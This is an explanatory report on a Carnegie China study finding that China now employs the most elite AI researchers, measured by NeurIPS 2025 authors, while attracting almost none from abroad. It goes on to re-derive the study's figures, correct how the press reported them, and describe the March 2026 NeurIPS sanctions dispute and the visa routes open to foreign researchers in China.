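# China's difficulty in attracting foreign AI researchers

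## What was reported in October 2026, and where did it come from?

China now employs more of the world's elite artificial intelligence (AI) researchers than the United States does, but almost none of them come from abroad. The evidence for both claims is a single study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, the think tank's East Asian research centre, and Binyi Yang published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* on 23 September 2026. They recorded where researchers with papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2025 had earned their first degrees and where they now worked. They found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had led by 46 percent to 27.

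China's government offers visas and research grants to attract foreigners to its laboratories. On 12 October 2026, the Indian news agency IANS reported those offers alongside figures from Ma and Yang's study in *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). The first half of the headline is based on data, although the data record the country of a person's first degree, not citizenship. The phrase "despite incentives" is an inference by journalists, since Ma and Yang did not test any incentive.

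### The people in the sample

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a selective annual meeting on machine learning. The 2025 edition took place in San Diego in December, with satellite events in Mexico City and Copenhagen. Its organisers accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined all the accepted papers and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the field's hubs.

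Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of AI. The label is generous, since there are 25,000 of them and many are graduate students. Below, "elite AI researcher" means anyone who wrote or co-wrote a paper accepted at NeurIPS, and "working in" a country includes studying for a doctorate there.

The study's method comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a series that MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, started in 2020 using authors from the 2019 conference. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that American institutions employed nearly 60 percent of these researchers and Chinese institutions 10.6 percent. Only about a third of the researchers with a Chinese first degree were in China. The second edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, covered the 2022 conference. It came out on 6 March 2024 with a press release,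 the Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024). By then, MacroPolo's researchers already saw more people staying in their home countries. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the series.

The third edition covers many more researchers than the others. For the second, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the team drew 186 papers at random and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. For the third, Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 authors, about 40 percent of the total. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used the career histories researchers enter on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. They processed the histories with AI coding tools, and people checked the results.

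### The figures

| Percent | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers in the sample who work in China | 27 | 41 |
| All researchers in the sample who work in the United States | 46 | 34 |
| All researchers in the sample with a first degree from China | 46 | 57 |
| Researchers with a first degree from China who work in China | 57 | 69 |

The last row is China's retention rate, the share of its own graduates who now work in the country. The rate is higher in the United States, at 89 percent, and lower in Europe, at 60 percent.

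The 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how many elite researchers in China took their first degree elsewhere. If 57 percent of the sample took a first degree in China, and 69 percent of those people work there, they make up about 39 percent of the sample. In total, 41 percent of the sample works in China, so only one or two percent works there after a first degree elsewhere. Allowing for rounding, that is between 60 and 200 people in a sample of more than 10,000. The share is much larger in the United States. Only 13 percent of the sample took a first degree there, so even with 89 percent of them staying, they account for about 12 of the 34 percent who work there. Roughly two thirds of the elite researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country.

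China looked much the same in 2022, when its own graduates accounted for about 26 of its 27 points. It overtook the United States by producing and keeping more researchers, with almost no contribution from graduates of foreign universities. Carnegie Endowment still puts China's net loss in the 2025 sample at 1,729 researchers and the American net gain at 2,145.

Ma and Yang's shares for 2022 differ slightly from those that circulated when MacroPolo's second edition appeared. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the American share at 42 percent, four points below Carnegie's figure. MIT Technology Review (2024) put China's share at 28 percent, one point above Carnegie's. The discrepancy may arise because MacroPolo recorded both the country where a researcher worked and the country where the employer had its headquarters,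 which differ for, say, a Tencent employee in California, but this is a guess.

China's share rose by 13 or 14 points, depending on the baseline, and both figures are well beyond the 7-point margin of error that MacroPolo gave for its 2022 sample. The American share fell by 12 points from the new baseline but only 8 from the old one, so the size of that fall is less certain.

### Foreigners, returnees and people who never left

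Whether China is struggling depends on whom it is trying to recruit. *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) lists three goals of Chinese policy: improving education at home, recruiting Chinese people living overseas, and recruiting foreigners. The IANS headline is only about recruiting foreigners.

Returnees are people from China who studied or worked abroad and came back. KrASIA, a news site that covers Asian technology, names two prominent ones. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Other researchers in China never left. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the argument, from a Hoover Institution and Stanford University study, that China now produces researchers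 for its most advanced models who have never trained, worked or published abroad.

Carnegie's retention rate combines researchers who stayed in China with those who left and returned. Someone with a first degree from Beijing, a doctorate from Pittsburgh and a job back in Beijing counts towards the 69 percent in the same way as a colleague who never left China. Ma and Yang describe the trend as Chinese researchers "staying put", but some of those researchers spent years abroad.

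The data has no category for foreign citizens. In the study, "Chinese-origin" researchers are those with a first degree from China, and "US-origin" researchers are those with one from the United States, whatever their citizenship. A researcher is "foreign-origin" here if they work outside the country of their first degree. MacroPolo was imprecise about this from the start. In 2020 it called such researchers "immigrants or foreign nationals", though it had recorded neither their birthplace nor their nationality.

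### From Carnegie to IANS

Coverage in the first week focused on China overtaking the United States. Two days after publication, The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) opened with Silicon Valley's fading pull on Chinese talent. The Pakistani newspaper also reported the sample size of 10,280 people and Ma's explanation of the shift, which was that the United States had tightened its visa rules while China had built a "formidable" industry with pay "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, a briefing for technology executives and investors, took the same line and reported that China's share had risen from 27.1 to 40.6 percent while the United States' had fallen from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. Stan followed on 28 September. All three covered China's retention of talent, and none focused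 on foreigners in China.

On 6 October Zeyi Yang wrote about the study in The New York Times. The Straits Times in Singapore and The Star in Malaysia reprinted the article. The IANS summary available to readers in Delhi on 12 October cites The Star as its source, so it was based on a reprint of Yang's article.

By that point, the story included material missing from Ma and Yang's six key takeaways. The IANS version opens by mentioning China's "special visas, research grants and other incentives", but the only visa rules in the takeaways are American ones, which Ma and Yang offer as a likely reason why more Chinese graduates stay in China. Unnamed experts also caution, reasonably, that many people in the sample chose where to study or work several years ago, so the data may not yet reflect recent American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

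IANS also omitted the 41 and 34 percent figures from its summary, so someone who read only that summary would not learn that China had overtaken the United States. IANS did mention that China has become better at keeping its own researchers, but gave no number. The Carnegie findings support the September headlines and the October one equally well, since a country can lead the world in elite researchers and still attract hardly any from abroad.

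### Where the wording shifted

The most widely repeated figure was the ratio of 30 to 1. Carnegie Endowment prints it under the label "talent flows" and, for comparison, gives the 2022 ratio as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. The 2022 wording describes a stock, the number of people in each place at one time. IANS wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one "made the reverse move from the United States to China", which wrongly turns one side of the comparison into a flow, a count of journeys. Carnegie's label made this mistake easy to make. A Chinese graduate who goes home after an American doctorate has made the reverse move, but is not counted as the "one" in the ratio, which includes only people whose first degree is American.

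Counting moves requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang did this in a separate study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which began with 100 Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019. KrASIA reported that by 2025, 87 were still there and 10 were back in China. Ten returns in six years is a small number, and it fits the general claim that most Chinese researchers who settle in America stay. But it is about one return for every nine people who remained, a higher rate than readers would infer from "30 to 1".

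A remark by Ma also changed meaning as it was reported. Among researchers working in the United States, the share of Chinese origin rose by four percentage points, while the group as a whole became a smaller part of the sample. According to IANS, Ma noted that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States" had gone up, which most readers will take to mean that a larger share of China's graduates now choose America. The opposite is more likely, given that the share working anywhere outside China fell from 43 percent to 31.

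IANS then credits the study with suggesting that "foreign-born scientists" are a critical source of American strength. This may well be true, but Ma and Yang classified people by where they earned their first degree, so they would count someone born in Chengdu who went to college in California as US-origin.

None of these slips overturns the main point. By the study's own figures, very few people with a first degree from outside China work in the country, and the ratio with the United States is lopsided even after falling from 46 to 30. The slips matter more for the question of cause. "Made the reverse move" suggests that researchers looked at the Chinese visas and grants and turned them down, but a count of where people are cannot show whether they ever considered going.

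Ma then presented the figures on 15 October in a talk for the National Committee on United States-China Relations, *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), and later wrote about them in The Washington Post. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 summarised the Post article on 19 November in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The headline translates roughly as "nearly six in ten of the world's top AI talents took their first degree in China, and 41 percent ended up staying there to work". A quick reader could mistake the 41 percent for China's retention rate, which is 69 percent.

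The same summary can be checked against The Economist's own analysis of NeurIPS authors, which found that 51 percent of those in 2025 had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. The 2025 figure is six points below Carnegie's 57 percent, so the exact level is somewhat uncertain, but the rise does not depend on Carnegie's sample.

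## Who counts as foreign in the study, and what does "30 to 1" measure?

The Carnegie study counts researchers as foreign if they took their first degree outside the country where they now work. Under that rule, the published figures imply that roughly 2 or 3 percent of the elite AI researchers in China are foreign, compared with about 65 percent in the United States. Journalists preferred the ratio of 30 to 1, but it is weaker evidence of this imbalance because it compares groups from pools of very different sizes. The earlier ratio of 46 to 1 was based on about three people, so the drop to 30 to 1 is weak evidence of progress for China.

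### How the study assigns people to countries

Ma and Yang say they followed the methodology of the earlier editions, which MacroPolo set out for the 2022 conference. MacroPolo's team recorded each author's first degree and highest graduate degree, and whether the author was still a graduate student. They also recorded the author's current employer, whether it was a company or a university, and the countries where it was headquartered and where the author worked.

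Kaiming He's career, which 凤凰网 retells from Ma's Washington Post article, shows how the rules apply. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he co-wrote the paper on deep residual learning that, by Nature's count, is the most cited study of this century. He is now a tenured professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and also works for Google DeepMind. The rules would classify him as Chinese-origin in both periods. They would place him in China during his Microsoft years, even though his employer was American, and in the United States today.

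MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China, so a mainland graduate who takes a job at a Hong Kong university counts as having stayed in China, and a German graduate who takes the same job counts as a foreign-origin researcher in China. Hong Kong's universities recruit heavily from abroad, so some of China's foreign-origin researchers probably work there. They would have entered under Hong Kong's own immigration rules rather than on Beijing's new visas.

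The first-degree rule certainly carried over to 2025, since Ma and Yang restate it. The treatment of Hong Kong and overseas offices presumably did too, given their general assurance about the method. But the team changed the size of the sample and the way they built it.

### Two different kinds of sample

MacroPolo sampled 186 papers, with 867 authors in total, rather than sampling researchers individually. Co-authors often share a country, and frequently a laboratory, so this sample provides less information than 867 researchers picked one at a time. For a share near one half, a random sample of 867 people would give a margin of error of about 3 points. A sample of 186 papers gives about 7, the figure MacroPolo published. The team warned that the margin is wider for subgroups, and foreign-origin researchers in China are a very small subgroup.

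A random sample as large as the 2025 one would be accurate to within a percentage point, but this sample may not be representative. According to Stan, it consists of the authors whose careers the team could trace in full, from first degree to current employer. Some people list only their doctorate on OpenReview. If Chinese graduates are more likely than Canadians or Germans to list a bachelor's degree, the study overstates China's share.

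The six-point gap between Carnegie's and The Economist's figures for authors who started out in China suggests how much this could matter, since the gap is far larger than chance would explain. The two counts agree on retention, with Carnegie finding that 69 percent of China's graduates had stayed and The Economist finding nearly 70 percent, as reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The retention rate therefore looks more reliable than the share of the world's researchers who started in China.

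The series uses a new set of authors at each edition, so it is not a longitudinal study in the usual sense of following the same people over time, although Ma and Yang call it the only "continuous longitudinal study" of elite AI talent. The conference has also grown, from 2,671 accepted papers in 2022 to 5,823 in 2025. Because each edition is a snapshot, the series cannot separate three possible causes of a rise in China's share: people returning, fewer people leaving, and researchers who were in China all along now getting papers accepted.

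### About a hundred people

The earlier estimate that one or two percent of the sample work in China after a first degree elsewhere used a rounded figure of 41 percent. Using the 40.6 percent from The Information instead leaves a remainder of 1.3 percent of the sample, or about 3 percent of the elite researchers in China. Because the other figures are also rounded, that 3 percent could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.7 percent.

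The Carnegie Endowment's net figures, a loss of 1,729 researchers for China and a gain of 2,145 for the United States, narrow the range, although Carnegie does not explain in its takeaways how it calculated them. "Net" almost certainly means the number of people who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, because this definition matches Carnegie's published shares of researchers with a first degree from each country, 57 percent for China and 13 percent for the United States. About 4,174 people in the sample work in China, and adding 1,729 gives 5,903 with a Chinese first degree, or 57.4 percent of the sample. About 3,516 work in the United States, and subtracting 2,145 leaves 1,371 with an American first degree, or 13.3 percent.

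The table gives the headcounts that follow. All but the last row are calculations from rounded figures.

| People in the 2025 sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in the country | 5,900 | 1,370 |
| Work in the country | 4,170 | 3,520 |
| Took their first degree there and work there | 4,070 | 1,220 |
| Work there, first degree from elsewhere | 100 | 2,300 |
| First degree from there, work elsewhere | 1,830 | 150 |
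| Net figure published by Carnegie | −1,729 | +2,145 |

The figure of 100 could be as low as 70 or as high as 130, depending on how Carnegie rounded the retention rate. The foreign-origin share in China is therefore between 1.7 and 3.2 percent, with 2.4 as the best estimate. Rounding hardly changes the American share, which is about 65 percent.

Carnegie writes that the United States "saw a net gain" in 2025, but the table counts moves made in any year. China's loss of 1,729 includes someone who left Beijing for Pittsburgh in 1998 and never went back, as well as a student who left in 2024. The loss is large mainly because China has so many graduates in the sample, 5,900, of whom 31 percent work abroad. As a share of the whole sample, China's net loss shrank slightly, from about 19 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2025.

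Earlier editions give no sign that China once had more foreign researchers or has recently gained many. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 29 percent of authors at the 2019 conference had a Chinese first degree, and that 37 percent of those were at Chinese institutions. That is 10.7 percent of the sample. About 11 percent of the sample was at Chinese institutions in total, so almost none of the authors there had a first degree from elsewhere. The same calculation for 2022 puts such authors at about half a percent of the sample, or some five people out of 867. The latest sample has a hundred but is twelve times as large, so their share has hardly grown.

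The foreign-origin share of researchers at American institutions has been fairly steady too. Sheehan and Zhuang put the US-origin share at 31 percent in 2019, which leaves 69 percent foreign-origin. *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, an essay that draws on MacroPolo's second edition, puts the US-origin share at 37 percent in 2022, which leaves 63 percent. The foreign-origin share in 2025 was 65 percent.

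### What "30 to 1" compares

The ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to US-origin researchers in China compares stocks, meaning the number of people in each country at a given time, as the net figures do. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), the Straits Times reprint of Zeyi Yang's article, nevertheless describes the one American graduate in China as having made "the opposite journey".

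Carnegie's takeaways omit the two headcounts behind the ratio, but both can be roughly estimated. According to KrASIA, 38 percent of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 were graduates of Chinese universities, and Carnegie reports a rise of four percentage points since then. If the share is now about 42 percent, about 1,480 of the 3,520 researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin. Dividing by 30 gives about 50 US-origin researchers in China, or half of the 100 foreign-origin researchers there.

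Only about 150 US-origin researchers in the sample work abroad, so the fifty in China would be around a third of them. That share is surprisingly high for a country said to have difficulty attracting foreigners. Many of the fifty are probably Chinese citizens who went home after college in the United States, though nothing in the study can confirm this.

The ratio also depends on the size of each group. The sample has 4.3 times as many Chinese-origin researchers as US-origin ones, so the ratio would be 4.3 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. The share of each group that has moved is a better measure of the difference in behaviour. About 25 percent of Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and 3.6 percent of US-origin researchers work in China, so the first group is about seven times as likely to have moved.

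In 2022 the pools were closer in size, with 46 percent of the sample Chinese-origin and 18 percent US-origin. The same adjustment turns that year's ratio of 46 to 1 into 18 to 1. The adjusted gap therefore appears to have narrowed faster than the headline ratio suggests, from 18 to 1 down to 7 to 1.

Some of that narrowing occurred because China now has more of the jobs. If every researcher in the sample were assigned to a post at random, regardless of where they had studied, there would be about 3.6 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China in 2025. The actual ratio is eight times that. The 2022 ratio was ten to twelve times what random assignment would have produced, depending on the estimate of the American share. By this measure, the imbalance has eased only modestly.

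Even this modest change may not be real, because the 2022 ratio is based on so few people. Of the 867 authors in MacroPolo's sample, 364 (42 percent) were at American institutions. By KrASIA's figure of 38 percent, 138 of those were of Chinese origin. If there were 46 of them for every US-origin researcher in China, the sample included three US-origin researchers in China.

The earlier ratio of 46 to 1 rests on only three US-origin researchers in China. With two, it would have been 69 to 1, and with five, 28 to 1, which is lower than the 2025 figure. The standard 95 percent range for a count of three runs from below one to nearly nine, which corresponds to ratios between about 16 to 1 and more than 200 to 1. The fall from 46 to 30 is therefore no evidence that American graduates have become more willing to work in China. The 2025 ratio is steadier, since it would take ten more US-origin researchers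 in China to bring it down from 30 to 25.

The two-country ratio is an odd measure of who attracts foreigners because it leaves out people from third countries, such as an Indian graduate in Shenzhen or an Iranian graduate in California. Across all countries of origin, the table lists about 2,300 foreign-origin researchers in the United States and 100 in China, a ratio of 23 to 1.

### Graduates and citizens

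Sheehan and Zhuang, who used the same rule, call the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". It misclassifies some people in both directions. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan and now works in Shanghai is counted as foreign-origin, and is part of the "one" in 30 to 1. A Pakistani citizen who took a first degree at Tsinghua and stayed in Beijing is counted as Chinese-origin, and is part of the 69 percent that China retained.

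These errors affect the count of foreign nationals in China in opposite directions. Suppose that 40 of the hundred foreign-origin researchers are Chinese citizens with foreign bachelor's degrees, and that 1 percent of the 4,070 Chinese-origin researchers in China are foreigners who studied there. The two groups would nearly cancel out, and the true number of foreign nationals would still be about a hundred. If the 1 percent were 3 percent instead, the number would be closer to 180. These proportions are invented, but they show that the foreign share stays at a few percent under a fairly wide range of assumptions.

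As a comparison of Chinese people with Americans, 30 to 1 is probably an understatement. *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* points out that the rule leaves out people who were born in China and took their first degree in the United States. Ma's Washington Post article mentions one of them, Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and went to college at Princeton. Counting by birthplace would add these people to the Chinese side of the ratio and remove Chinese-born returnees from the American side. If half of the fifty US-origin researchers in China were born in China, the ratio would be at least 60 to 1.

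### Two American figures for 2022

The Carnegie Endowment has published two different figures for the American share in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang gave 42 percent, and nine months later Ma and Yang gave 46 percent, though both pairs were writing about the same edition of the tracker.

The American share rose by more than four points, or about 38 people, while the Chinese share fell by about one point. A simple clean-up of the data would not produce this pattern, because dropping authors whose workplace the team could not establish would have raised both countries' shares.

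The earlier guess that one of the figures counts people by their employer's headquarters would fit better. Google's staff in London and Microsoft's staff in Beijing would then count toward the American share. If Ma and Yang's 46 percent is a headquarters figure and their 34 percent for 2025 is a workplace figure, they have overstated the American decline, and the fall of 8 points is the one to trust. The ratio of 46 to 1 is at best weak evidence for this reading, since it gives a whole number of people, three, with the 42 percent figure and 3.3 with the 46 percent figure. The discrepancy remains unexplained.

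Another apparent mismatch is probably due to rounding. MacroPolo said in its second edition that 47 percent of authors had a Chinese first degree, while reports on the new study give 46 percent. Carnegie says the share rose by 11 points to 57 percent. A rise from 46.6 to 57.4 is 10.8 points, which rounds to 11, so the 46 and 47 percent figures may well refer to the same share.

None of this affects China's lead over the United States in 2025 or the estimate of a hundred foreign-origin researchers, which uses only data from that year.

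### What one conference misses

The study includes only people who publish at NeurIPS, but much of the work on the most advanced AI models never goes to a conference. Companies keep some of it secret and publish some in their own reports. The Hoover Institution examined seven such papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and counted 356 authors, up from 223 a year earlier. Thirty-one of them appear on all seven papers. A count based on NeurIPS would include these researchers only if they also had a paper accepted there.

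The NeurIPS figures are a poor guide to who works at any one American company. By the estimate above, about 42 percent of NeurIPS authors in the United States have a first degree from a Chinese university. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list suggested that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. There is no reason to expect the NeurIPS figures to be a better guide to a Chinese company.

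Broader definitions also change the results. The research data company Digital Science, whose figures 凤凰网 also quotes, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. Carnegie's sample has 4,170 in China and 3,520 in the United States. Ma and Yang defend their narrower group on the grounds that it captures the people most likely to advance the technology, and that using the same conference each time allows fair comparisons between years.

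### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

The second part of that defence depends on researchers in every country continuing to submit papers to NeurIPS. In March 2026, many in China threatened to stop after the conference's organisers published a new rule barring submissions to that year's edition from organisations under American sanctions. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the rule affected several Chinese technology companies, including Huawei. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters described it as an expansion of an existing ban. The organisers said their California-based foundation had to comply with American law.

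According to Caixin Global, senior Chinese researchers quickly resigned from their roles, and the China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computing professionals, urged its members to disengage from the conference unless the rule changed. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology, a national science body, also condemned the rule, saying it "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

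The organisers withdrew the rule that same day, said they had issued it in error and apologised. Paul Triolo, who studies US-China relations at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Wired the episode was "a potential watershed moment" (*AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, 2026).

Even after the reversal, the conference handbook still tells authors that the foundation is under American jurisdiction and must follow American sanctions and trade restrictions, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Some researchers wanted the foundation to move abroad. By April, The Wire China (2026) was reporting that Chinese scientists were alarmed that an international conference could exclude them with almost no notice.

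Even a partial boycott would badly distort a later edition of the talent study. If one in six authors based in China had stayed away in 2025, the United States would have come out ahead as the place where most elite researchers work, and China's retention rate would have dropped from 69 to 65 percent, without anyone moving. Researchers who published at a Chinese conference instead would look the same in the data as researchers who had left the field.

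Chinese authors may keep submitting anyway, as they did after a similar dispute. The China Computer Federation, which also grades conferences, had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of the 2026 meeting by a Chinese technology news site, found that the downgrade had not led Chinese researchers to submit less. They submitted more papers than anyone else, though visa problems kept many of them from attending.

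Not attending the conference would not affect a study like Carnegie's, since MacroPolo noted that authors do not have to attend to have a paper accepted. NeurIPS 2026 is the first edition that could show an effect of the dispute. It has split its workshops among Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, from 11 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026), so only the Atlanta site requires an American visa.

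## What does China offer foreign researchers?

To get nearly anything China offers, a foreign AI researcher first needs a Chinese host, meaning an employer, university or laboratory that will sign the forms. The government created the K visa for young scientists without a host, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. Ten months later, the Foreign Ministry's list of visas still did not include it. Researchers who find a host can receive cash, cheap housing and sometimes permanent residence, but the biggest national schemes mostly benefit Chinese scientists returning home.

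The Straits Times mentioned "a visa for scientists" and "lucrative research grants", which are separate offers. The central government handles the visa, which comes with no money. The grants come from ministries, universities and city governments, and a researcher who wins one must still get a visa in the ordinary way.

### The K visa as officials described it

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the K visa on 16 July 2025, and Premier Li Qiang signed it into law on 7 August as Order No. 814. The order, listed on Shanghai's government website as the *Decision of the State Council on Amending the Regulations* (2025), applies nationwide. According to legal publisher LexisNexis, it adds one item to each of two articles in the rules on foreigners' entry and exit. One item creates a K visa for "foreign young scientific and technological talents who come to China". The other requires applicants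 to meet conditions set by the "relevant competent authorities". The order does not specify an age limit, eligible subjects or a length of stay.

Officials from four ministries and agencies explained some of this a week later. *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports their explanation that applicants can qualify by holding a bachelor's degree or higher in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from a recognised university or research institution, or by teaching or doing research at one. *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists* (2025), in Times Higher Education, reports that the state broadcaster CCTV used a stronger word, "renowned". The difference could decide many cases. A graduate of one of the Indian Institutes of Technology would presumably qualify under either word, but a graduate of a small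 provincial college might qualify only under "recognised".

Chinese officials promised K visa holders more entries, longer validity and longer stays than the twelve existing visa types allow, but gave no numbers. Holders may take part in educational, cultural and scientific exchanges and in "relevant entrepreneurial and business activities", according to the government's announcement, *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025). They do not need an invitation from an employer or institution in China.

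That same month, a *China tax alert* (2025) from the accounting firm KPMG listed what was still undecided: the age range, the technical fields, the visa's validity, how long a holder could stay and what happened to holders who wanted to remain. The nearest guides to the age range are the limits in similar schemes. Times Higher Education cites a cap of 45 in one programme for foreign scientists and 40 in a fund for young scientists overseas, so researchers in their early forties cannot tell whether they would qualify.

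Officials did not list salaried employment among the activities the K visa covers, and this point caused a good deal of confusion. China Daily quoted KPMG as saying the visa "opens up a new pathway for entry into China for work purposes", and early coverage elsewhere likened it to the H-1B, the American visa that lets skilled workers work for the employer who sponsored them. Wilde (2025) explains in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?*, published on a jobs site for foreigners in China, that the K visa does not by itself let its holder work for anyone. Wilde considers it closer to the British and Japanese visas that let graduates stay for a while and look for a job.

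Shanghai requires all foreign employees to have a work permit "regardless of nationality, visa type, or employment duration", according to the municipal government's guide *Applying for a Foreigner's Work Permit in Shanghai* (2026). A K visa holder could therefore visit laboratories, give talks, meet investors and probably register a company, but would need a permit before taking a paid job at a university or company. The guide's wording suggests that founders who pay themselves a salary from their own start-up also need one, though this is less clear.

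### Can anyone apply for it?

Officials said that Chinese embassies and consulates would post the detailed conditions for the K visa on their websites. China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses, expected them before the visa's launch on 1 October 2025. On 24 December, Wilde reported that embassies had still not published any procedures and that the official Chinese Visa Application Service Centre did not list the K visa.

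A year later, the Foreign Ministry's *Visa Application Instructions of the People's Republic of China*, in the version posted in August 2026, cover all twelve older visa letters, from C for the crews of aircraft and ships to Z for workers, but not K. On 22 October 2026, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai issued a *Notice on Chinese Visa Application*, which explains the whole procedure for people applying in India. The body of the notice mentions eight types of ordinary visa, but not K. This is weaker evidence than the ministry's list, because the documents for each category are in an appendix.

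The one claim to the contrary comes from a travel company's guide, Travel of China's *China K Visa*, which says that by mid-2026 more missions had "quietly added K visa pages" and that Shanghai had published guidance. It also gives a typical validity of two to three years. But it names no embassy or consulate that accepts applications, and it is careless elsewhere. For instance, it describes a 144-hour visa-free transit, although the limit has been 240 hours since before the K visa existed. Shanghai's website has an entry for the State Council's order, which may be the only guidance the guide refers to.

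The K visa exists in law, but as of late 2026 most people who qualify seem to have no published way to apply for it. Some missions may well be taking applications by now.

China was also slow to implement the R visa, for high-level specialists. It announced the visa in 2013 but, according to Wilde, did not publish workable rules until 2017. At the same pace, the K visa would become usable in 2029. Wilde attributes the K visa's delay partly to the number of agencies involved, since the visa affects employment, residence permits and social insurance, and partly to official caution after a heated public debate about jobs.

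### The routes that work

The R visa is for people with senior standing or scarce skills. The Foreign Ministry describes them as "high-level talents and specialists whose expertise is in urgent need", and leaves it to other authorities to define who they are. Under Beijing's *Instructions for Foreigners Applying for Port Visas*, foreigners who arrive without a visa can get a talent visa at the port of arrival if the city's personnel departments recognise them as high-level talent. Senior staff of technology companies approved by the city also qualify, as do people certified by the institution inviting them. A well-connected laboratory can therefore bring in a senior researcher very quickly, but a newly qualified researcher without a host has little evidence to show the authorities.

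Most foreign researchers with a job would use the ordinary work route, which has four steps:

1. The employer obtains a notice from the local personnel authorities that approves a work permit.
2. The researcher takes the notice to a Chinese embassy or consulate and applies for a Z visa.
3. After arrival, the employer and the researcher complete the work permit itself.
4. Within 30 days of entry, the researcher applies to the local police for a residence permit, a deadline that Shanghai repeats in *Applying for a work visa* (2026).

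Work permits come in three categories: A for "high-end talent", B for most other professionals, and C for temporary and other workers, including some interns. Sichuan Agricultural University's *Required Documents for Long-Term Foreign Expert* (2025) lists only two groups who can apply for a permit without leaving China: people in Category A who entered on another type of visa, and foreigners already working in China who change employer but keep the same occupation. Under that list, a K visa holder who found a job but didn't qualify for Category A would have to leave and return on a Z visa. The government could add an exception to the K visa rules, and would have good reason to, because a visa for exploring opportunities is much less useful if the holder has to leave after finding a job.

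Beijing has loosened its work permit rules for some young foreign graduates, who can qualify without work experience but still need an employer. Guidance that Tsinghua University gave its students in 2024 describes a scheme for foreigners aged 18 to 35 from well-known universities, normally within two years of graduating. They need average marks of at least 80 percent, a letter of recommendation and a signed contract that pays at least the local average wage. Their employer must be in one of the high-technology sectors or zones the city favours, and must hire at least as many young Chinese as young foreigners in the same year. The city also limits the total number of foreigners in the scheme.

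A separate permit for interns is even narrower. The *Guide to Work Permit Application (Category C)* (2026), from the Shanghai Hongqiao One-Stop Service Center for Overseas Talents, covers young people from France, Germany and Singapore, so applicants from India or the United States would not qualify.

| Route | Who it is for | Chinese host | Salaried work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
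| K visa | Young people with a science or technology degree or research post | Not needed | Not without a work permit | In force, but not on the Foreign Ministry's list |
| F visa | Visitors on exchanges and study tours | Letter from an institution or an individual | No | Open |
| R visa | High-level or urgently needed specialists | Usually, in practice | Not without a work permit | Open |
| Z visa | People with a job in China | Employer must act first | Yes, with work and residence permits | Open |

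China rarely grants permanent residence. *China Permanent Residence for Foreign PhD Holders in Shanghai* (2026), from the advice site Ikky in China, describes one of the easier routes, which is for foreigners with doctorates who already work in Shanghai. The city also has a local scheme for people already working there, which the jobs site eChinacities describes in *Shanghai's New Overseas Talent Residence Permit*. It replaced an older permit on 1 July 2025 and should run until at least the middle of 2030. AI is one of its priority industries, so an AI researcher in Shanghai has a somewhat better chance than most foreigners.

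### Money for people who have a host

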